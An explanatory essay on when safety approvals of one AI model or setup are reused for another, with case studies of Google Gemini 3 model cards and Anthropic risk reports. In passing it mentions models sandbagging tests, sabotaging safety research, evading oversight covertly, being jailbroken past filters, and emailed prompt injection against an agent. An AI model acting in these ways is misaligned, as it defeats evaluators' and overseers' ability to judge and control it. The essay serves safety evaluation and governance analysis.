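# When the approval of one AI model or setup is used to justify deploying another

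## What an approval covers and how it comes to be applied to something else

Before a company or public body uses an AI system, someone has to decide that it is acceptable to deploy. This approval may come from the developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, and it is based on evidence from one system in one set-up. But AI systems change often, and people who release a new version or buy the system for a new job frequently cite the old evidence instead of collecting new evidence, which is sometimes justified.

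Suppose a company tests a customer-service chatbot by having testers type in questions and read the answers. They find very few bad ones, and the company publishes a safety report. Three months later, it connects the chatbot to its customers' email accounts, so that the chatbot can read messages and send replies on its own, and releases this new product under the same report. The report is still accurate, but the testers never watched the chatbot open an email that a stranger had written to trick it, or send an email itself. A person could ignore a bad answer on a screen, but the new product can send one under the customer's name.

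### What makes up a configuration

The chatbot and the email assistant share a model but differ in configuration, which means everything that fixes how a system behaves. For a system built on a language model, the main layers are these:

- The weights, the numbers that training produced. Some developers also attach an adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that adjusts a model without retraining all of it.
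- The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation.
- Any documents or databases that the system looks things up in while it answers.
- Settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of each word) and the numerical precision at which the provider runs the model.
- The computing effort that the system may spend on each answer.
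- Filters that screen what goes in and what comes out.
- The scaffold, also known as a harness: the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, several steps or several copies of itself. The permissions on those tools belong here too.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) go through a similar list to find where the model stops and the wider system begins. They define the model as only the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. This includes weights and adapters but not system prompts, databases or temperature, while filters can belong to either the model or the system, depending on whether they were trained. But Sun and colleagues note that providers often bundle the bare model with filters and system prompts and sell the whole package as a "model". So "it is the same model" may mean that the weights match or that the entire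 package does, and someone reading a safety report often cannot tell which.

The outer layers of a setup can affect its results more than the model inside. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and varied five parts of its configuration. The agent's starting knowledge, a few paragraphs of instructions, affected its results more than the model's size did, even though the largest model had about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest and any developer would announce the two as different models.

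Computing effort is easy to overlook because the product's name doesn't show it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes tests that let models read and write far more text per attempt than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5 million added about 8 percentage points on average when the models got no feedback, and about 15 when they were told whether each answer was right. On a medical benchmark, an even larger increase added almost nothing. A test score therefore describes a model at a given level of effort, and nobody can assume in advance how much the effort matters for a given task.

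### What an approval rests on

Most approvals of general-purpose AI start with the developer's own evaluation. The developer tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, sometimes lets outside groups run their own tests, and publishes the results in a system card or model card, which also describes the model's limits and safeguards. Outsiders take part largely on the developer's terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

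The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment." *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues also point out that safety cases for the most advanced AI models mostly argue about what a model can do, without specifying an application or environment. Such a case is easy to reuse for another product, but it contains little about any particular product. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, lists how far arguments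 and evaluations generalise among the open questions.

A regulator's sign-off is the most formal kind of approval. A public authority examines a product, usually on evidence that the maker supplies, and permits it for a stated purpose. That evidence covers one product in one use, but people are tempted to treat the permission as a general certificate of quality because it has legal force.

Each of these approvals has a validity boundary, which is the set of configurations, uses, places and dates for which its evidence holds. Few approvals state this boundary. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that every published claim about a model's good behaviour should say which deployed configurations the evidence supports. Deciding what such a statement must contain, including the dates it covers, is harder than it sounds. The Oxford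 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) holds that an evaluation of a model with frozen weights stays valid until the next update, while an evaluation of a model that keeps learning from its users would start to become outdated at once. Even with frozen weights, an evaluation can stop being valid before the next update, because a company can rewrite the system prompt or add a tool at any time without changing the weights.

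### Five arguments for extending an approval

People who apply an approval outside its boundary usually have a plausible reason. Five arguments cover most cases, and each relies on a premise that people seldom write down.

A developer may argue that a new system is safe to deploy because it is less capable than one already tested. If experts could not get a large model to help them make a weapon, a smaller model from the same family presumably could not help them either. The tested model is called the reference model because its results stand in for the other's. The argument works only if the danger comes from ability and the new system is weaker at the particular tasks that make the reference model worrying, not just weaker on average. Much danger doesn't come from ability. For example, a weaker medical adviser makes more mistakes, and a smaller model may be easier to talk out of a refusal.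 The comparison also has to be fair. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models outperform older ones mainly when they can use a lot of computation, so a test that allows little computation can make two models look equal when one is much more capable.

One argument for reusing an approval is that the system has not materially changed. Laws and company policies often require a new assessment only after a substantial modification, so somebody has to judge whether a change is substantial before any testing. That person has to assume that small changes to the design make small changes to the behaviour. This assumption failed in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, at least for task performance, because adding instructions looks like a minor edit but had the largest effect. European rail regulation does not rely on this assumption. According to the *Clarification note on safe integration*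 (2022) from ERA, the EU's railway agency, whoever adds or modifies an element must assess the risk "regardless of the significance of that change". The assessment for a small change can be short.

A third argument is that the tested model fell short of the danger level by a wide enough margin that the next few versions will fall short too. Some developers build such a margin into their policies by setting an alert threshold below the capability threshold at which extra safeguards become compulsory. Anyone who uses this argument is forecasting that ability will not outgrow the margin before the next full test. They also need an accurate measure of the tested model's ability. On a set of hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off, while the later ones mostly kept improving up to the largest budget. If a score is still rising when the testers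 stop, the true margin is smaller than the measured one by an unknown amount.

Another argument for reusing an approval is that the model is the same and only the scaffold is new. This assumes that good behaviour depends on the weights and so carries over to the new scaffold. Some of it surely does. But *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* describes a trial of three models in four scaffolds each, in which one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one measure of behaviour and had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The sample was small (180 in all), so a modest effect on GPT-4o could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the trial is evidence that a scaffold's effect can't be measured once and applied to every model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) goes further, concluding that safety scores from direct use of a model do not transfer to scaffolded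 versions of it.

In the last of the five, the product stays the same but is used somewhere else. The approval carries over only if the new setting makes no demands that the old tests left out. The best-known failure of this premise comes from outside AI. Furniss reported in 1996 that the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost that June because it flew with a guidance unit from the older Ariane 4 that nobody had tested for the new launch environment. The unit's good record on Ariane 4 was evidence only about its use on that rocket. The official inquiry, in ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), found that the rocket lost all guidance information 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began. It blamed errors in the specification and design of the unit's software, and added that the "extensive reviews and tests" of the Ariane 5 programme had not included adequate testing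 of the unit.

People often combine these arguments without noticing. The company with the email assistant changed the scaffold and the use on the same day, so it needs two of the arguments to be true at once.

### The case for reusing evidence

None of this shows that reuse is wrong, and a rule of "retest everything, always" would be a bad one.

Cost is the most obvious objection to repeating an evaluation, though perhaps not the strongest. By the figures in *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass of one software-engineering benchmark can cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Such sums are negligible for a leading AI company but not for a university group or a hospital, and it is often the hospital that changes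 how the model is used.

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often share one slow connection with other testers. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. If the same few specialists had to test every small update, they would have less time for the releases that are really new.

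Cheaper testing would help somewhat. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. AISI warns that the savings may be lower for leaner tests, and long, expensive tests tend to be lean already. The tool is also designed to require more data when a model succeeds very rarely, as happens in many tests for dangerous abilities.

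Retesting can also make people less safe for a while. Suppose users discover a phrase that gets the chatbot past its filter, and engineers have a fix the next morning. If the fixed system, as a new configuration, needs a full set of tests before release, the company must either leave the known flaw in place for weeks or switch the product off. A developer who faces that choice every time will make fewer fixes.

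More fundamentally, nobody can ensure that the tested system and the deployed one are exactly the same. SecureBio spent its eight days testing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 saved before its release, so applying the findings to the product already required an inference. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, points out that when a model's weights are secret, an outside evaluator cannot control the provider's route for serving the model, the numerical precision and the usage limits all at once. Nobody could test every possible configuration either. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts, with three or four options each, and that already made 432 configurations. They also found that about 54% of the variation in scores came from rerunning the same configuration, so even an unchanged system will not repeat its results exactly.

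An approval that covered only the exact thing tested would therefore cover nothing in use, so approvers have to decide which differences matter. Older branches of engineering have workable ways to do this. The UK Ministry of Defence lets one safety case report cover several minor variants of a system, with an appendix for each or a compatibility table. It also accepts data from earlier use, or from another country's approval, but expects the contractor to show that earlier experience applies to the updated system. European safety practice has a method for judging a new system by an existing one, under strict conditions that davidjosearaujo summarises in *Use of reference system*. The old system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must resemble those of the new system, and the old system's safety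 measures become requirements for the new one.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes the same discipline for AI. Each piece of evidence would carry a record of the configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence that depended on the thing changed. For the email assistant, tests of whether the chatbot gives sound answers might remain valid, while any evidence that assumed a human reader would lapse. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice, as Srivastava acknowledges. It requires knowing the dependencies, which is much harder for a language model than for a railway signal. It also requires careful records, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists tracking versions and evidence among the unsolved difficulties of keeping a safety case current as the system changes. Like the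 defence and rail rules, the scheme puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the old evidence.

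## Google's Gemini 3 models, where one version's test results are cited for the next

Google publishes enough about its Gemini models for outsiders to follow an approval from one version to another. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index page of the company's AI laboratory, lists nine general-purpose models in the Gemini 3 series between 18 November 2025 and 2 September 2026, or about one a month. Google ran its full set of tests for dangerous abilities on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and approved at least five of the others by citing those results. (Google builds its Pro models for the hardest tasks. Flash models are faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite models are cheaper still.)

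### The rule on retesting

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets the rule on when to test again. It is built around capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. The thresholds cover helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and speeding up or automating AI research. If a model reaches one, Google has to write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before a public release. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. They cover weapons and a model's ability to evade oversight.

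Google sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold, and the gap between the two is its safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the buffer is there so that if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, "we can assume models developed before the next regular testing interval" will stay below the capability threshold.

Suppose Google could measure an ability on a scale where the capability threshold is 100, and no model gained more than 25 points between two full tests. An alert threshold of 75 would be low enough, because a model that scored 74 could not have a successor above 99. But a model that scored 90 could have a successor that reached the capability threshold by gaining 10 points. Google's real alert thresholds can combine test results with expert judgement, but the same logic applies. The assumption about the next models holds only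 while the tested model is below the alert threshold.

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind has to assess how close the model is to the capability threshold and draw up a response plan. The plan usually calls for more safeguards. If Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold.

A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company. A later version gets one only if two conditions both hold:

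1. It has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance than the last version that Google fully assessed.
2. Google believes that this improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Google looks at things like the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks to decide whether performance has materially improved. To decide whether the improvement matters for safety, it may also run lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

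Google's earlier rule was stricter. A material increase in performance was enough to trigger a further risk assessment, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). There is a good argument for the newer rule, because a version that has become much better at translation has improved materially, but another round of weapons tests on it would probably waste the experts' time. The drawback is that Google now has to judge a model's dangerous abilities before deciding whether to measure them, and the lightweight tests that could inform this judgment are optional. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says the new version makes it easier to see when Google reassesses a model, but criticizes the framework because it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability."

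One strength of the rule is that Google compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, which is often not the previous release. Small improvements therefore add up across releases and should eventually count as material. If Google compared each version only with its predecessor, confidence in the cited results would fall with each release.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash

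The series began with a full evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, but even that relied partly on results from earlier versions. Google DeepMind ran its full weapons evaluation on "a similar earlier version" of the model, and the outside testers also tested an earlier version. Google then used general capability tests to check that the final version had not materially changed, and ran a few more weapons tests on it as a precaution. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices with biology, but the Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro.

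Gemini 3 Pro stayed below every capability threshold but, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cyber. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the old alert threshold for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised one, although it did at least as well on the biology question sets that Google discusses. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but the change means that "below the alert threshold" in one report can't be compared directly with the same phrase in an earlier one.

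Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) makes the simplest of the arguments for reusing test results. It says Google could rely on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro, and 3 Pro had not reached any capability threshold.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got its own full evaluation in February 2026. Google DeepMind ran most of it in Deep Think mode, in which the model spends more computation on each answer. This is normally the cautious choice, because if the model can't do something with extra effort, it presumably can't do it without. In cyber, however, Google tested both modes, and Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of the computation. It showed no greater ability even at high levels of effort. In the other domains the card reports only Deep Think results, and Google in effect applies them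 to the ordinary mode too. The model reached the alert threshold only in cyber.

In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) no longer described the new model as less capable than the reference model. It said instead that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but was not materially better than 3.1 Pro in the areas that matter for severe harm, and was therefore "unlikely" to reach any capability threshold. On 21 July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) used almost the same words about two more models. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyber, Google ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash and found both below the capability threshold.

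The Flash-Lite card mentions no such testing. That is probably fine, because Flash-Lite was behind 3.1 Pro on seven of the nine scores the two July cards share and level on one. The standard wording doesn't show how much stronger the argument is for Flash-Lite than for 3.6 Flash.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported a new full evaluation in August. Google found that the model did not reach any capability threshold or tracked level. Less than three weeks later, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relied on that evaluation.

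| Model | Date of card | Google built it on | Full evaluation that Google cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 3 Pro | 3 Pro |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 3 Pro | its own |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Pro |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | its own |
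| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash |

From May to July, Google cited the reference model's test results for models that did not descend from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash both descend from 3 Pro, but along separate lines, and no model in the Flash line had a full evaluation of its own until August. The framework's retesting rule covers later versions of the same model, so it fits this situation only loosely. A model in a separate line could in principle gain an ability that the reference model lacks, so comparing the two matters more than it would for a parent and its direct successor.

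### Gemini 3.6 Flash and a reference model that it outscored

In its model card for 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind says it evaluated 3.1 Pro because that was "the most generally capable model" at the time. The card's table gives ten scores for each model. 3.6 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on all ten, and even 3.5 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on nine. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, they scored 49% and 12%. Google still concludes that 3.6 Flash "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the domains its framework covers.

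These scores don't show that 3.6 Flash was dangerous. The capability thresholds for AI research are much more demanding than either benchmark. To reach the lower one, a model must already have sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. A model can get much better at well-defined engineering tasks and still be far from that. Coding scores also reveal little about a model's ability to help with weapons, and Google's testers had found that 3 Pro's answers in that area lacked the detail an attacker would need.

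The gap may also be smaller than the table suggests, because Google ran most of the safety evaluation of 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, while the table lists the model only as "Gemini 3.1 Pro". If the table's scores come from the ordinary mode, 3.1 Pro with Deep Think may have been closer to 3.6 Flash, or even ahead of it. This could also be what Google means by "most generally capable".

But the scores make it hard to accept that there was no material increase. Machine-learning research is one of the framework's domains, MLE-Bench tests part of it, and 3.6 Flash's score was one and a half times the reference model's. Perhaps Google means that the increase left the model well short of any threshold. That would be a reasonable claim, but it concerns the framework's other condition, whether an increase undermines the case for accepting the risk. By denying that there was any relevant increase,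 Google avoids explaining why this one was acceptable. Skipping a full evaluation would have been harder to justify under the November 2025 rule.

In the 3.1 Pro evaluation, Google DeepMind measured research ability with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with scores scaled to human performance. The model averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for 3 Pro, and stayed below the alert threshold. The card for 3.6 Flash has no RE-Bench score, so readers can't compare it with 3.1 Pro on that test. It also has no scores from the additional cyber testing and no description of the "assessments" behind the claim that nothing material had changed.

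Later evidence supports Google's conclusion that 3.6 Flash was below its capability thresholds, but not the method Google used to reach it. Google DeepMind built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the new model scored higher on most benchmarks, including DeepSWE (65.3% against 48.6%). The full evaluation still found 3.7 Flash below every capability threshold. In AI research it was below even the alert threshold, because it could finish individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a research project without human help. If the stronger model was below the thresholds, 3.6 Flash very probably was too. But Google published this evaluation three weeks after the model card for 3.6 Flash, so it wasn't available to anyone deciding in July whether to rely on that model.

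### Gemini 3.8 Flash after two alerts

In the August evaluation, Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for weapons, whereas 3.1 Pro had been below it in February. Some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios. Google still judged it to be below the capability threshold, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get some of the details.

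Google also ruled out the lower, tracked level "with reasonable confidence", partly because the model lacked the "actionable depth" to complete the harmful projects Google is most concerned about. This is hard to reconcile with what some of the experts obtained, unless they supplied the missing depth themselves.

In cybersecurity, 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. The model card gives no cybersecurity scores and refers readers to a separate framework report.

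The alert threshold gave warning before a model became dangerous enough to need a safety case, as Google intended, but the warning may have come late. In May and July, Google had said that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were not materially better than 3.1 Pro in any of the framework's domains. On the biology benchmarks in the August card, 3.6 Flash is only about 2 to 7 percentage points behind 3.7 Flash. So 3.6 Flash may already have passed the alert threshold for weapons, though it's also possible that Google's tests had changed since February. The cards don't include enough information to tell. Google had at least strengthened the weapons and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash before releasing it.

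For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind reports no material gain over 3.7 Flash in the framework's domains and concludes that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold. The safety buffer can't support this conclusion for weapons or cyber, because Google's assumption about the next models applies "if a frontier model does not reach the alert threshold", and 3.7 Flash had reached that threshold in both domains. People outside Google know only that 3.7 Flash was somewhere between 75 and 100 on the imaginary scale above.

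Without the buffer, the conclusion depends on how far 3.7 Flash was from the capability thresholds and on how similar the two models are. Google has a decent case on similarity. It built 3.8 Flash directly on 3.7 Flash, so the two are closer than 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro were. It also compared them domain by domain, which is right because a large gain in office work may have no bearing on weapons capability. Its "assessments" may well have included the lightweight tests that the framework allows. If 3.8 Flash did no better than 3.7 Flash on the same automated weapons and cyber tests, with the same computing effort, that would be real evidence, and much cheaper than another round of expert testing.

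However, automated questions would reveal little about how much steering the experts had to do, which is what kept 3.7 Flash below the weapons threshold. A version that needed less steering could be more dangerous even if it knew no more biology. In cyber, a comparison at low effort could miss a gain, because Google advertises 3.8 Flash as better at software engineering, a skill that attackers can use, and warns that the model may use more tokens at higher effort levels.

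Google may have checked all this, but the 3.8 Flash card mentions no additional testing in either domain, despite two alerts. With 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google had treated a single alert as a reason to test each new version in that domain and report that it had done so. The conclusion about 3.8 Flash is still more likely right than wrong, given how closely the models are related, but readers have to take it on trust. Google could provide evidence with little effort by rerunning the cyber challenges and one of the weapons scenarios on 3.8 Flash and publishing the results next to those for 3.7 Flash, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

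Under the framework, a model that reaches no threshold is acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. Safeguards, which Google says it recently strengthened, are a further protection but not the formal basis of the approval. They also depend on how a model behaves, which can change from one version to the next even when its abilities do not.

In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". A critic objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they came from. Google has since done more than the spokesperson promised. Each of these Gemini 3 cards includes new results from automated tests of whether the model follows Google's content rules, along with new testing by specialist teams. For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind found that violations in the multilingual test had risen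 by 5.4 percentage points since 3.7 Flash, although its reviewers judged nearly all the flagged losses to be false alarms or not egregious. That test isn't about weapons, but it detected a change between two closely related models, which Google could report because it had tested the new version.

### A new reference model

Google ran new assessments of Gemini 4 Argon against the capability thresholds and tracked levels, with independent outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation. The framework requires this for a new frontier model. The assessments appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages. The model's card is dated 13 October 2026, the same day that Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

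Later Gemini 4 models will presumably be able to cite these results, so any mistake in them could affect several approvals. The weapons chapter has a section on whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. If it did, the margin would look too wide for every later model that Google approved by comparison with Argon.

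## Anthropic and OpenAI safety reports that cover several releases

Google writes a model card for each Gemini model that cites tests of an earlier model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also publishes a report every few months on the risks of everything it has deployed, and cites that report when it releases something new. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, often documents a new model as an update to an existing system card. These practices avoid much repetition, but they make it harder for readers to tell which findings come from the new model.

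### When Anthropic has to write a new analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that Anthropic offers to the public on the report's coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any model that only Anthropic's staff can use if that model could pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. Similar models can share one analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping.

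New releases don't get a Risk Report of their own. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a single model only in two situations:

1. It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
2. It concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than every model analysed so far. It then has 30 days to publish.

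Misalignment here means that a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. The worry about automated research is that AI could do enough of the work of building AI to speed up progress dramatically.

The best feature of this policy is its regular schedule, under which a model released the day after one coverage date should appear in the next report, at most about seven months later, whether or not anyone thinks it is special. The conditions for an earlier analysis are weaker. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", and the first condition concerns only ability, so a new model that was no more capable than the last but behaved worse would not meet it. The second condition might apply to such a model, since Anthropic's staff normally use the company's own models.

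Google compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed, whereas Anthropic compares a new model with any whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. This is a problem because a few pages in a card can raise the threshold at which the next model needs its own analysis, even if those pages rely heavily on an older report.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model that got one, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated since that assessment. Effective compute combines the raw computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition when Anthropic released it in August 2025, so the company published a short addendum to the Opus 4 system card, with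 some automated tests that the policy didn't require.

The old rule was crude, because a model can become better at something dangerous without a fourfold rise in compute. But it left Anthropic less room for judgement, and its six-month limit prevented the company from releasing small updates indefinitely without a full assessment. The current policy also sets a time limit, but for the company's reports rather than for each model.

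### A report that set conditions for later models

Anthropic's clearest attempt to state when a safety argument stops applying is a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the organisations using it. Anthropic designed the report's argument to apply to later models with similar abilities and risks, and ended the report with the conditions such a model would have to meet. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met them and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

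Anthropic left out most of the evidence it had gathered since Opus 4's release so that it could reuse the argument for new models, which have no record of real use on their first day. Months of real use are some of the best evidence anyone can have about a model, so Anthropic accepted a weaker case for Opus 4 by leaving it out.

The exclusions include Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. A rule that admitted any model less capable than Opus 4 would probably have included it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists the extension to future models separately from the claim that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk. This separation is useful because someone can accept that a model is safe and still doubt that the reasons apply to its successor.

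Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used a much simpler rule for which models its section on automated research covered. The section concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and applied this conclusion to "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". The rule is reasonable for this threat, as long as the other model is weaker at research in particular.

Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR (2026) found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR reached the same verdict in an updated version of the review, which took account of changes Anthropic was planning to make. METR's objection is to the argument, and the risk may well have been very low anyway. But the claim about every weaker Claude model rested on the claim about Opus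 4.6, so the gap in the evidence affected those models too.

METR published these reviews in May. By then Anthropic had passed the boundary with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In April it had written a separate analysis of misalignment for that model, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

### Models that do not advance the frontier

For several releases after Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that the new model was no more capable than one it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concluded that the model did not advance "the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 said that the model was the most capable Sonnet so far but did not go beyond the larger Opus and Mythos models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found that model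 "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was then the most capable model open to the general public.

This resembles what Google did with Gemini 3 Flash, but Anthropic did more testing. It evaluated Opus 4.8 on weapons, automated research and misalignment, and it tested Sonnet 5 in several of the areas its policy covers. Anthropic used the comparison with a stronger model to help interpret these new results, not to replace them.

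New tests are especially important for misalignment because it doesn't depend only on ability. Anthropic seems to recognise this. It rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnets, an increase that a comparison with the frontier alone would not have shown. For Opus 5, it reported no new concerning alignment properties and also considered the model's covert capabilities, meaning its ability to evade the company's oversight unnoticed.

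Anthropic had promised further sabotage reports for models that exceeded Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 at first applied this promise to "all future models" of that kind. In February, Anthropic corrected the wording to "all future frontier models" to match the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. The corrected promise doesn't cover a model that exceeds Opus 4.5 but isn't near the frontier, as may well be true of a cheap model in 2027.

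### Claude Opus 5.5 and its three kinds of evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reaches its conclusions about biology, automated research and misalignment in different ways.

For biology, Anthropic distinguishes two levels of capability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the higher level, CB-2, can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only CB-1, based on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. The two models differed only modestly across the whole set of biology evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

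This is a good way to reuse a finding, because Anthropic had identified what held the reference model back and checked whether the same things held back the new one. Google could have done this for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose predecessor stayed below the weapons threshold partly because experts had to steer it. However, it is unclear whether having "several" of the same weaknesses is enough to rule out CB-2 for the new model. It is enough if any one of them would have ruled it out for the reference model. If Anthropic had relied on all of them together, an improvement on the others would matter.

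Anthropic also chose the right version of the reference model when it compared the ability of Opus 5.5 with that of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that these are two configurations of one model, and that Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A comparison of ability should use the version with fewer restrictions, since the safeguards could hide what the model can do. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

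Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5.1 on automated research. It judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its research staff, and its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Those measures cover the company as a whole. A model's effect on the pace of research can show up only after researchers have used it for a while, so measures taken by release day mostly reflect earlier models.

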